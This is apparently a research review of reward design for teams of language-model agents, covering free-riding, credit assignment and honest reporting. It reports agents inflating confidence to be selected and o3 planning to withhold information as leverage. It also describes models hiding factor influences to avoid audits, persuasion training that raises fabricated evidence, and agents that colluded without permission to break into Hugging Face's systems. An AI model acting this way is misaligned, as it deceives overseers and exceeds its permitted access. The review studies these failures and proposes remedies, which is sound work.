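Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score does not change the average direction of the Thinker's training, as long as the solo score does not depend on what the Thinker wrote. On average, the Thinker still learns to raise the team's score. The subtraction can make learning less noisy, because the Thinker no longer gets credit for questions the Solver would have answered correctly anyway. The proof does not cover another step in CCPO, which compresses extreme differences.

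In a second setup, three agents vote on an answer. CCPO removes one vote, recounts the rest and compares the results, without the models having to generate new text. If all three voters are right, removing any one vote doesn't change the result, so each agent has a marginal contribution of zero. This is the same problem as with the two sorting functions.

The voting experiment is the most direct comparison of CCPO with a team reward. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, three small models reached 43.5% accuracy when trained on a shared reward and 45.0% when trained with CCPO. The paper gives no margin of error for the difference.

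For the Thinker and Solver, Li and colleagues compared CCPO with ReMA, an earlier method that uses a joint reward. CCPO did better on MATH500 for all four models they tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. They report that it was also the best on other mathematics tests, but those results are mixed. If a blank is counted as zero, CCPO scored higher in nine of the other 20 comparisons, ReMA scored higher in nine, and two were ties.

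When Li and colleagues deleted the Thinker's text after training, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points in the three models they tested this way. The trained Solvers therefore benefited somewhat from the Thinker's text, but most of their accuracy did not depend on it.

Chen and colleagues object that removing a message measures the value of having the agent there, not the value of the particular message it wrote. Compared with C3, removal shifts the credit of every alternative message at the same step by the same amount. This keeps the alternatives in the same order but can distort comparisons between agents. Whether this is a flaw depends on the designer's purpose. To improve the Thinker's messages, a designer needs to compare them with one another, but the decision whether to pay for a Thinker depends on how the Solver does without one.

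### Helpful acts that other agents cannot see

An agent may also benefit from help without knowing that anyone gave it. Malenfant and Richards studied this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, using two small neural networks in a simple grid world. Each agent has a locked door and earns 0.5 points for opening it. If both doors open, each agent earns another point. The agents share one key, so the first to use it must drop it before the other can open its door.

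Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner dropped it there or never picked it up. The agent that drops the key gets no immediate reward, and it earns the larger reward only if its partner later finds the key and opens the other door.

Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine learning algorithms, and in every case the agents opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. One of the algorithms was COMA, a well-known method that uses a learned critic to compare each action with its alternatives. With several of the algorithms, agents learned to drop the key less often than random agents do. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their own door was open did not solve the problem.

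Malenfant and Richards then told each agent its own last action. With this information, agents trained by a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions that led to high rewards more likely, began to succeed much more often than random agents. Knowing its last action, an agent could connect dropping the key with the later reward. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX, another algorithm designed for teams, still failed. The policy-gradient agents' results varied widely between runs until the researchers added a correction to the learning rule.

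These were small networks with limited memory, and they could not send each other explicit messages. Language-model agents with a full written history might do better. A shared code repository should record contributions when they happen, because the agent that benefits may have no way to identify them later. An adoption bonus could encourage agents to share the key by rewarding an agent whenever its partner picks up what it dropped. But the agents could then earn more by passing the key back and forth than by opening the doors.

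### Few methods assign credit to messages

A single message can decide the outcome of a long project. In an earlier survey on training teams of language models, Zhang gives the example of a critic that rescues a 1,500-step run by pointing out why a plan will fail. If every message gets equal credit, the critic's warning earns no more than a routine status update.

That survey collected 84 papers, systems and benchmarks up to May 2026. It labelled 23 of them as working at the level of whole agents and only two at the level of messages. One of the two used the outcome of a debate as a reward, and only C3 estimated what would have happened if a message had been different.

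Zhang's survey of credit assignment covers work up to the end of July 2026 and includes 56 core methods. Most divide credit among the steps of a single model's work, and only four mainly divide it among agents. Zhang lists credit for useful communication as an open question. Neither survey covers the whole field, and Chen and colleagues cite newer work that reruns a team's task without one of its messages. Even so, there is little published evidence on rewarding agents for individual contributions.

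### When nobody can run the alternative

Measuring contributions takes more computation as teams grow. Removing each agent in turn takes one extra run per agent. An exact Shapley calculation requires a result for every possible combination of contributors: 1,024 for ten contributors and over a million for twenty. Designers can instead estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Zhang describes one such method, SHARP, with a reported average improvement of 14.1% over other multi-agent methods. SHARP also used the team's overall reward and a reward for using tools well, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of the Shapley part alone.

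C3 can also require a lot of computation. If no runs were shared between steps, trying four alternatives at every step of a ten-agent chain and continuing each one four times would generate about 760 messages per problem, compared with 10 in an ordinary run.

Chen and colleagues' method is exact, apart from random error, only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. This includes every message a later agent reads, the contents of its memory, the results of its tools and the decisions about which agent acts next. A truly random component can be drawn again, but this adds noise. If the software cannot recreate the original situation, for example because a website or database has changed and cannot be restored, the method is no longer guaranteed to be exact, and more computing power does not help.

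A designer may not be able to tell from existing records of who adopted what even whether a contribution helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, illustrated here with a database. Suppose half of all tasks use an old version of the database and half use a new one, and the log does not record which. Agents adopt a skill for every task with the new version and for none with the old, and all the tasks succeed.

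Two possibilities would produce exactly the same log. The skill might work on both versions, while working without it would fail on the new one. Always adopting the skill would then raise the average success rate by 50 percentage points compared with never using it. Or working without the skill might succeed on both versions, while the skill would fail on the old one, so always adopting it would lower the success rate by 50 points.

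Reuse across tasks makes this problem common. An agent might publish a skill in January that others adopt in June, with different models, tools and data. The full benefit may take months to appear, and by then nobody can recreate the original conditions. Zhang's survey includes AutoResearch, a system that passes feedback from one research trial to related ones, but Zhang does not count it among the core methods because the system does not directly estimate what caused a result.

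A repository could get better evidence by withholding a skill from a random selection of tasks. Other differences between tasks, such as the database version, would then tend to balance out. The gap in success rates between tasks with and without access to the skill would estimate the average benefit of making it available.

This would take many tasks. Suppose 72% succeed with the skill available and 60% without it. With 100 tasks in each group, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the 12-point gain could be due to chance. With 500 in each group, the margin falls to about 6 points. A popular skill could reach that many tasks, but a specialised one might never do so.

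Near-duplicates would still cause trouble, because agents denied one version could use another. The repository would have to withhold all the versions together and then decide how to divide the credit among their authors. The experiment will also underestimate what a skill's author contributed if other agents have already built its main idea into their own code, because the tasks without the original still benefit from that idea.

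## What does rewarding the whole group do to each agent's effort?

A group reward gives an agent a reason to do work that mainly benefits others, but the agent may still do too little. If each agent bears the whole burden of its own work and receives only a share of the benefit, it can do better by leaving the work to others. If each agent receives the group's full reward, it gains nothing by slacking, but training may fail to teach it that its work matters. People often call both problems free-riding, but they need different remedies because the first comes from how the reward is divided and the second from how agents learn.

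### When each agent gets only a share

Economists study the first problem with the public goods game. Each of n players can pay a cost c to add v points to a common pot, which all the players then split equally. If k players contribute, each contributor earns

kv/n − c,

and everyone else earns kv/n. A player's own contribution therefore brings it v/n. The group gains from the work whenever v is greater than c, but the player gains only if v/n is greater than c. When c lies between v/n and v, free-riding is the rational choice.

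Suppose each of five coding agents can spend 4 points of computing on tests that save the team 10 points of debugging, and the team splits the savings equally. If all five write tests, each earns 10 − 4 = 6. If one stops, it earns 8 and the other four earn 4 each. Every agent has the same incentive to stop, but if all five do, they each earn nothing.

The temptation to skip the work grows with the size of the team. In a team of two, an agent receives 5 of the 10 points, so writing tests is worth the effort. In a team of twenty, it receives only half a point. In the team of five, a bonus of more than 2 points whenever teammates adopt an agent's tests would make writing them worthwhile, even if the tests were useless.

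### When each agent gets the full reward

If each of the five agents receives the team's whole gain instead of a fifth of it, an agent that writes tests gets 10 points, minus 4 for the effort. It would therefore lose 6 points by stopping.

Training can still produce what researchers call lazy agents, which learn to do little. Suppose a team succeeds 80% of the time if one agent checks its teammates' code carefully and 75% of the time if that agent approves everything. Checking is the better policy, but an agent that approves everything still receives the full reward three times out of four, and each of those rewards makes it more likely to approve everything again. The advantage of checking shows up only in the average over many runs, and the team would need roughly 560 runs of each kind before the 5-point gap was twice its standard error.

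Early mistakes can make this worse. Once one agent can do the task, a teammate's first clumsy attempts to help may lower the group's score, and training then discourages the teammate from trying. In Malenfant and Richards' shared-key game, agents trained with several algorithms also failed to learn a helpful act that would have benefited both of them. Rewarding each agent's marginal contribution gives a clearer signal but takes extra runs.

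### Paying agents to contribute in sequence

MAC-SPGG, a method that Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, designed for teams of language models, is aimed at the first problem. The agents work one after another on the same task. Each sees either the previous agent's text or everything written so far, and the last agent's text is the team's answer. An evaluator scores every agent's text, and agent i receives

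−cost + γ × s²/B + (ρ/n) × S − P (only if S is below B).

The cost is mainly the number of tokens the agent uses. The agent's own score is s, the final score is S, and B is the score the team needs to succeed. The second term is a bonus for the quality of the agent's own work, the third is its share of the team's result, and P is a penalty that every agent receives if the team fails.

The bonus in this version depends only on the agent's own score, so an agent earns it for a good draft even if the next agent ignores that draft. The published version of *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces s² with s × S, so the bonus also grows with the team's final score. Neither version checks whether later agents used the draft.

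In the 2025 version, Liang and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium if ρ, γ and P are large enough. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its choice at any point in the sequence, given how the others would respond. In this game's equilibrium, every agent contributes and the team succeeds.

The proof depends on how large the payments are. One condition is that ρ/n, the agent's share of each extra point, is greater than the highest cost of producing an extra point. In an ordinary public goods game, that alone would remove the incentive to free-ride. Here it does so for the last agent, whose score is the team's score, but earlier agents affect the result only through what later agents do with their work. If B is 1 or less, as it would be for accuracy measured from 0 to 1, any positive γ then meets the condition on the bonus.

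The proof also assumes that every agent scores above some positive minimum, because language models always write something when prompted. The conclusion that every agent contributes is therefore partly assumed, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium relies on this. The proof further assumes that each gain in quality takes more effort than the one before. The theorem shows that large enough rewards make effort worthwhile, but it doesn't show that small rewards would prevent free-riding.

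In the experiments, each agent had a separate policy that was trained with reinforcement learning and chose settings to guide the agent's language model. The teams had three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Turning on the mechanism raised accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points across four comparisons on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 1 to 12 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

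The baseline makes the mathematics gains look larger than they are. Without the mechanism, the teams solved 74% to 79% of the GSM8K problems, while one of their members, Qwen3-8B, solved 92% on its own when given a few worked examples. With the mechanism, the teams solved 93% to 96%. Most of the improvement therefore made up for accuracy the teams had lost by working in sequence.

The order of the agents mattered at least as much. When the smallest model went last, GSM8K accuracy fell to between 61% and 72%, even though both larger models had already worked on the problem, which suggests that good early work helps little if the last agent can't use it. Liang and colleagues report no direct measure of effort, so the results do not show whether any agent had been free-riding before or stopped.

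### Rewarding a team for its best result

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, trained teams in which every agent receives the full team reward. Their method, s³, uses several copies of one small model with no leader and no assigned roles. Each copy works on its own version of the task and decides when to send messages and when to read them. The reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × the share of the team's token allowance used),

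where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A failed team earns nothing however many tokens it used, because charging for failure would reward a struggling team for giving up early.

Jha and colleagues considered two alternatives to counting only the best outcome. The table compares all three before the deduction for tokens.

| Outcome | Best outcome | Sum | Average |
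|---|---|---|---|
| One of four agents is right | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| All four agents are right | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| All eight agents in a larger team are right | 1 | 8 | 1 |

If the group's reward is the sum of its agents' scores, a larger team gets a larger reward just because it is larger. If the reward is the average, every agent has a stake in its own answer being correct, so agents tend to work alone first and then debate until they agree. If only the best outcome counts, an agent can spend its time helping a teammate without being penalized for having no answer of its own.

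Rewarding the group for its best outcome also means that three wrong answers don't lower the reward if the fourth is right. That works in training, where the software has the correct answer to check against. A team that has to choose one answer without it would need another way to reject the wrong ones.

The token charge makes some idleness worthwhile. If four agents each use half their allowance and the team succeeds, the reward is 0.875, but it rises to 0.906 if one of them does nothing and the team still succeeds. The fourth agent's work is worth its tokens only if it raises the team's chance of success by more than about 3.6%, for example from 70% to above 72.5%. An agent that would add less than that saves resources by staying idle, so low effort alone does not prove that training has gone wrong.

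Jha and colleagues tested the team reward on a task in which each agent holds one number and the team must produce the full sorted list. Teams of four succeeded 93% of the time with the team reward, but only 13% of the time when each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list. They succeeded 35% of the time when the model was instead trained to imitate its own successful teams.

Agents rewarded individually learned to free-ride. Sending a number used tokens and helped only the sender's teammates, so more and more agents read their messages before sharing, and many eventually stopped sharing. With the team reward, agents learned to share first. By the end of training, about 80% of the teams had settled on one broadcast from each agent.

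The team reward did not produce lazy agents here, partly because nobody can complete the list if one agent keeps its number to itself. The code checker's work, by contrast, changes the team's chances by only 5 points.

In a second task, the agents searched a branching maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Individual rewards worked about as well as the team reward, because an agent could use a teammate's report to earn its own reward. The team reward made a difference only in the task where agents gained nothing for themselves by helping. When agents in the maze couldn't send messages, success with the team reward fell by 19 percentage points, and they explored more of the same rooms as each other.

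All the teams trained with four agents, but some of the benefit remained when the teams were larger. In the number task, teams of eight succeeded more than twenty times as often as those trained by imitation. Every method struggled with teams of sixteen. Even if each number has a 95% chance of reaching a given agent, that agent receives all the other agents' numbers 86% of the time in a team of four but only 46% of the time in a team of sixteen.

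Jha and colleagues used models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and trained each condition once, so the size of the gap could change with more runs. They also saw agents trust unchecked reports. A team reward gives agents a reason to send true information, but it does not teach the recipient to recognise an error.

### When training turns teammates into rivals

s³ makes eight attempts at each problem with separate teams and compares each team's reward with the average of the eight. Everything an agent wrote in a better-than-average team becomes more likely, and everything written in a worse one becomes less likely. It matters that the comparison is between teams, because comparing members of the same team can reverse the effect of a group reward.

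*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in GRPO, a common method for training language models. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, gives each a reward, and subtracts the average reward from each answer's own. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training makes that answer more or less likely. The "group" in the title is this set of answers from a single model, not a team of agents.

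Subtracting the average does no harm when each reward depends only on its own answer. If an answer also affects the others' rewards, it changes the average. Gao and colleagues prove that GRPO then trains each answer on its own reward plus α times its total effect on the other answers' rewards, where

α = −1/(K − 1)

and K is the number of answers. To raise the group's total reward, α would have to be +1. The negative sign means that an answer loses credit for helping the others and gains credit for harming them. With larger groups α approaches zero, so the effect on others drops out of the calculation but never counts in their favour.

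If every answer receives the same group reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the reward, however good or bad the result.

The helper and the shortcut from the earlier example show how this could affect adoption. Suppose a designer compares four teammates with one another in this way, and one of them writes code that the other three adopt. Each adopter gains 1 point if the code is the helper and loses 1 point if it is the shortcut. The table leaves out the effort of writing the code.

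| Contribution | Author's reward | Each adopter's reward | Average | Author's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper, no adoption bonus | 0 | +1 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| Shortcut, no adoption bonus | 0 | −1 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Helper, 1 point per adoption | 3 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Shortcut, 1 point per adoption | 3 | −1 | 0 | +3 |

Without an adoption bonus, training discourages the helper and encourages the shortcut. With the bonus, the helper's author gets a positive advantage, but the shortcut's author gets one twice as large, because the damage to the adopters lowers the average reward. The proof covers answers that a model samples independently, so it does not cover teammates that read each other's messages, but the subtraction in the table works the same way in both cases.

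Gao and colleagues use Team-GRPO to correct the problem. It gives each answer credit for the change it makes to the group's average reward, multiplied by the number of answers. This credit is a form of difference reward. In the example, even without an adoption bonus, Team-GRPO would give the author +3 for the helper and −3 for the shortcut.

The Team-GRPO experiments used a 9-billion-parameter model and rewarded it for giving varied answers. In one, the model had to reproduce the spread of opinion in different countries. With two answers per question, GRPO pushed the model towards the most popular opinion and raised its error from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. In an open-ended writing test, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers out of ten from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it slightly to 4.56. GRPO produced better single answers, so an evaluation of single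 answers alone would have missed the loss of variety.

Methods that compare separate runs of a whole team avoid the rivalry between agents. Gao and colleagues make this point about MAGRPO, a team-training method that Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed for joint writing and coding in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The same reasoning applies to s³. These methods can still produce lazy agents, because they give every member of a team the same credit.

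### How ready-made models treat a group

Models also bring habits from their earlier training. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five commercial models in a game without training them further. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. They keep the rest, but if the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy all their savings. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

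One of the models, Grok 4.20, usually contributed far more than its share. Huynh and colleagues placed each of the other four models in groups with between one and five Grok players. As the number of Grok players rose, all four except Qwen3-235B contributed less. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units when all five partners were Grok.

Not all of this was free-riding. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly stopped contributing once the pool reached its target, after which further contributions were wasted. GPT-5.6 Luna gave less from the start, while the pool was still short, which is closer to the usual meaning of free-riding. Groups with a Grok player nearly always reached the target, so the main effect was that Grok contributed a larger share.

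A small shortfall in one agent's contributions did more damage when the group had no surplus to cover it. Qwen3-235B typically contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the tenth. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Within a group, a player that contributes less than its partners has a higher expected payoff than they do, unless the group misses the target and catastrophe is certain to follow. Huynh and colleagues simulated what happens if players copy whichever model earns more. When the whole population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its partners. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 whose members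 mixed at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Comparing agents only with their immediate partners therefore rewards the wrong behaviour, for much the same reason as in GRPO.

Some models hold back even when it saves them nothing, which is not free-riding in the economic sense. In the information-sharing game of Yadav and colleagues, GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests truthfully. Yadav and colleagues also classified the private reasoning that the agents wrote before acting. About 39% of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Such notes may rationalise a choice rather than cause it, but they match what o3 did when software made all its requests for it.

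Competition may partly explain why the agents held back. When Yadav and colleagues hid the other agents' earnings, the public messages and each agent's record of its own thoughts, output rose by 22% for o3 and 49% for GPT-5-mini. It fell by 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, which may have used the public information to coordinate. Because all three kinds of information were hidden at once, the experiment cannot show whether comparing earnings made the agents hold back.

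### Giving up too much for the group

An agent can also do more for a group than it was asked to. In the catastrophe game, which had no group reward, four of the five models paid into the pool even when the risk was zero and the money protected nothing. Grok 4.20 gave 37.4 of its 40 units. When players got a neutrally worded prompt saying that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid in almost nothing at zero risk, but Grok still gave 36.7.

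In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests communicated without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), some agents risked their own chance of success to run experiments for the others. The group recruited agents that were near the end of their runs or had seen forbidden answers, and one concluded that its own score might already be close to worthless. OpenAI says it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from multi-agent training (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026).

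Training on a group reward could explain the sacrifices. Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of solving their own task. If one gives up its chance to try something that doubles the others' chances, the expected number of solved tasks rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The sacrifice lowers that agent's reward if it is trained on its own score but raises it if it is trained on the group's total. It also raises the reward if only the group's best outcome counts, because the chance of at least one success rises from 41% to 59%. An agent that learned this habit might keep it in a test where no other agent shared its score.

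A rival explanation is that an agent gives up its score because a message told it to, without any such calculation. Agents that work under a coordinator may earn their rewards by following instructions they find in their surroundings, even if they don't understand how their part helps the whole. If they carry that habit into a new setting, they may obey another agent's message even when it has no authority over them.

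If a group reward taught agents to make sacrifices, they should do so more readily when the others stand to gain more. If they are following instructions instead, it should matter more who asks and how firmly. The accounts include some signs of both. Axios reports that one agent urged another to accept a sacrifice because it could "save hundreds", which is an argument about the group's benefit. OpenAI describes an agent that paused over an action it considered unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a go-ahead with a deadline. This shows how much an instruction from a peer could matter, although the agent was not giving up its score.

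Some of the sacrifices may need neither explanation, since an agent that believes its score is already lost gives up little by helping. Other agents refused to take part, so whatever caused the behaviour did not affect every agent equally. OpenAI's post does not describe the reward used in its multi-agent training, including whether agents shared one, so it is unclear from the public account which explanation is right. OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which addresses the second explanation more directly than the first.

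## Do agents exaggerate or mislead peers in order to be adopted?

An agent rewarded for each adoption can earn more by making its work look better than it is. The evidence comes from experiments with related designs, in which researchers told agents they would benefit if a coordinator selected their work, rewarded a model during training for changing a listener's mind, or instructed one agent to persuade another. Agents exaggerated or made things up under each design, although some models refused and some listeners were not persuaded.

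### Paying agents to be selected

Systems with many agents often ask each one how confident it is and use the answers to decide whose work to pass on. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* tested what happens when an agent benefits from having its work passed on. For each of 200 web searches, six agents offered material, and a coordinator used the material from the two that reported the highest confidence. The researchers kept each agent's material, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same model for a final confidence between 0 and 1, so the agent could change only that number.

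| What the agent read about its pay | Average change in confidence | Agents that crossed the selection cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request to report again | 0 | 0% |
| A benefit for being selected | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit plus a score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The changes are relative to the neutral request, and the percentages cover agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection. A rise of 0.218 would take a confidence of 60% to about 82%. The coordinator had only two places, so it could not have selected most of these agents together. If they all exaggerate, the coordinator loses the information it asked for.

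The agents responded to this payment as soon as they read about it, without any training on it, which suggests that describing an adoption bonus in a prompt could have a similar effect.

### Why an accuracy score is not enough

The accuracy score in the last row is a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which an agent expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what it believes. This one is a version of the Brier score:

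1 − (r − y)²

Here r is the reported confidence, and y is 1 if the work turns out to be good and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent believes its work has a 60% chance of being good. If it reports 60%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.76. If it reports 80%, its expected score is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.72. Exaggerating by 0.2 lowers its expected score by 0.04, which is 0.2 squared.

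Squaring the distance between r and y gives the agent a reason to report honestly. If the score were 1 minus the unsquared distance, the agent would expect 0.52 for an honest report of 60% and 0.60 for claiming to be certain.

A proper score guarantees honesty only when it is the agent's whole reward. If the agent also gains b from being selected and needs to exaggerate by d to get there, exaggerating pays whenever

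b > η × d²,

where η is the weight on accuracy. An agent that believes 60% and needs to report 65% loses only 0.0025 from its accuracy score when η is 1, so almost any selection benefit outweighs the loss. A designer could make η a hundred times larger, which would raise the loss to 0.25. But an agent at 64% would still lose only 0.01, and in a large enough group some agent will always be just below the cutoff.

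Adoption has the same shape. A peer either takes up a contribution or does not, so a slight exaggeration can bring the whole bonus.

Better self-knowledge does not remove the problem either. Discussion among agents halved the squared error of their beliefs. The researchers then simulated agents that held these improved beliefs and were rewarded both for being selected and for accuracy. Their reports led to the same selection as honest reports would have in only 2.5% of searches.

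### Audited Pivot Scoring

The remedy that *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* proposes, Audited Pivot Scoring, removes the gain from crossing the cutoff. Before anyone reports, the platform announces what each place is worth, how much an agent benefits from selection and how likely an audit is. Once the reports are in, it takes four steps:

1. It selects the agents whose reports promise the greatest total value.
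2. It deducts from each selected agent the benefit that selection brought.
3. It charges each selected agent for the value that the other agents lost because it took a place. The other agents' reports determine this charge.
4. It audits a random sample of all the work, including work it did not select. Each audited agent receives an accuracy score and, if the platform selected its work and the work was good, the value of its place.

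The platform scales up the payments in the last step to make up for the work it did not audit. With a 30% chance of an audit, it multiplies them by about 3.3, so an agent's expected payment is the same as if the platform audited everything.

Suppose there is one place, worth 1 point. Agent A believes that its work has a 60% chance of being good, and a rival has reported 70%. If A reports honestly, it loses the place and expects 0.76 points from the accuracy score. If it reports 71%, it wins the place and expects 0.60 points for good work, but it loses 0.70 points for displacing the rival. Its expected accuracy score also drops slightly, to 0.748, so its expected total is 0.648, which is 0.112 less than if it had reported honestly.

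If A believed 80% instead, an honest report would win the place and earn 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 on top of the accuracy score. If A understated its confidence, it could lose that gain. A second-price auction works on the same principle. The winner pays the runner-up's bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them.

The charge alone would leave some freedom to exaggerate, because an agent that would win anyway would face the same charge whether it reported 80% or 99%. The accuracy score removes this freedom, because an agent maximises it only by reporting its true belief. The researchers prove that an agent that misreports by d loses at least η × d², whatever the other agents report.

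A simpler scheme, Compensated Proper Scoring, also makes honesty the best choice. It deducts the selection benefit and pays for accuracy, but omits the other payment and the charge. In the example, falsely reporting 71% would reduce A's expected pay by 0.012, compared with 0.112 under Audited Pivot Scoring. An agent that calculates perfectly will be honest under either scheme, but with the larger loss, an agent can miscalculate by more and still see honesty as the best choice.

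Both schemes stop exaggeration by taking back the benefit of being selected, which is what an adoption bonus adds. This is a problem if the bonus is meant to encourage good work. Under the simpler scheme, an agent that correctly reports that its work is worthless gets the same score as one that correctly reports that its work is perfect. Audited Pivot Scoring does better because a selected agent keeps the amount by which its work is expected to beat the alternative. However, the proof assumes that the work is finished before anyone reports, so it does not cover how much effort agents put into the work.

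### How models responded to the payment rules

The researchers then gave the models a tool that listed the expected pay for every possible report. The tool did not point out the best option, and each model still chose its own number.

| Payment rule | Average distance from initial belief | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Searches with the same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection benefit plus accuracy score | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
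| Compensated Proper Scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Real models reported almost honestly once selection no longer earned a reward. The simpler scheme produced the intended selection more often than Audited Pivot Scoring, whose advantage appeared mainly in simulations that added random errors to the expected payments. In those simulations, Audited Pivot Scoring reduced mistakes that changed the selection from 17.2% to 11.2%, even when both schemes used the same scale of payments.

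The tool also made exaggeration more common under the flawed rule. With the selection benefit and the accuracy score, 51.6% of agents crossed the cutoff without the tool and 75.3% with it. The two tests used different prompts, so the tool may not explain the whole increase. Still, better calculation will make an agent more honest only if the rule rewards honesty.

Another simulation shows how much damage exaggeration can do. Six specialist agents diagnosed each of 50 database faults, and the system could pass on only two diagnoses per fault. Software then chose the confidence reports that earned each agent the most. The system met the benchmark's standard for success in 50.0% of cases when agents earned only the selection benefit, 62.7% with the accuracy score added, and 90.7% with Audited Pivot Scoring. A version of the difference reward, which pays an agent for what its work adds to the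 result, reached 82.7%.

The scheme depends on knowing exactly what an agent gains from being selected. When the researchers' estimate of this benefit was off by 5%, Audited Pivot Scoring produced the intended selection in 46.5% of cases, and the simpler scheme did so in about 15%. Adoption on a marketplace might also bring an agent a better reputation or more customers, and a platform would struggle to measure either precisely. The proof also does not cover collusion.

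Auditing less often takes fewer resources but makes pay much less predictable. With a 10% chance of an audit, the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full auditing. An agent's average pay stays the same, but a model that learns from these payments would need many more attempts to detect small differences.

### When agents can avoid an audit

A platform that can audit only a few claims might want to check the boldest ones first. This can give agents a reason to hide things, as *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows with a single model that explains its own answers. The model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the question influenced the answer. To check a rating, software alters that part three times and counts how often the answer changes. The model loses points for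 the squared difference between its rating and the measured effect, but only on the parts the software checks.

Suppose altering any part changes the answer half the time. An honest rating is then 0.5, but three trials can never show a change in exactly half the cases, so an honest model loses an average of 0.083 points per audit. If higher ratings attract more audits, a model that rates every part 0 avoids all audits and loses nothing.

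Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving some audits for parts chosen without regard to the ratings. In this example, a model that rated everything 0 would lose 0.333 points on each reserved audit. If the platform reserved a tenth of its audits, that loss would average 0.033 points for every audit in the budget, which is still less than the 0.083 an honest model would lose. The platform would have to reserve more than a quarter of its audits before an honest model lost less than one that rated everything 0.

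In the paper's simulation, an agent always picked the best-paying report. It falsely rated 36.9% of the parts as 0 when audits followed the ratings, but rated every part honestly when audits ignored them. Having a tenth of the audits ignore the ratings was enough in most of the paper's own data, with the agent rating about 98% of the parts honestly, presumably because most parts either clearly mattered or clearly did not.

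They also tried giving the agent a bonus for each audited part it had rated as important. With this bonus, the agent stopped hiding influences but began inventing them, giving ratings of about 0.39 to parts that had no effect.

The same problem could arise with shared code. If a marketplace mainly inspected skills that declared a need for internet access, authors could avoid inspection by not declaring it. Random inspections would give them less reason to hide it.

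Zhang and colleagues then had five commercial models choose from a menu of ready-made reports. When the menu showed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always hid influences if audits depended on the ratings, and nearly always chose honesty if audits did not. When the models had to work out the rewards from a description of the audit rule, their choices changed much less between the two rules.

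In the first of these tests, the models were told to maximise reward and in effect only had to pick the largest number on a list. The test shows that they would choose a dishonest report in an artificial task when its advantage was spelled out, but it gives little evidence of whether they would find that advantage themselves. In the confidence study, the models exaggerated without being given a list of payments. They could see without any calculation that a higher number made selection more likely, and an adoption bonus would make the benefit of a good sales pitch just as obvious.

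### Training a model to persuade

If misleading messages earn more reward, reinforcement learning makes them more common, even if the model doesn't understand the incentive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* studied this with small models that played the prosecutor in cases from London criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913.

The prosecutor, a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters, had a fixed list of evidence from the real trial. A larger model, which could not see the list, played a juror. The prosecutor sent three messages, and after each one the juror gave its probability of convicting the defendant. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small amount for following the required format. It was instructed to be honest, but the reward did not depend on honesty.

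The researchers trained prosecutors against a neutral juror, whose belief started at 50%, and a stubborn one, whose belief started at 10%. Against the stubborn juror, training increased the average rise in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.9.

Fabrication increased too. The models went from about one claim per game with no basis in the evidence before training to more than six after 100 training steps against the stubborn juror. They also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

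Across 8,800 conversations, the juror's beliefs changed more when the models used fabricated or distorted evidence, but also when they used logical argument. The reward did not favor honest persuasion over misleading persuasion.

### Why a stubborn listener made matters worse

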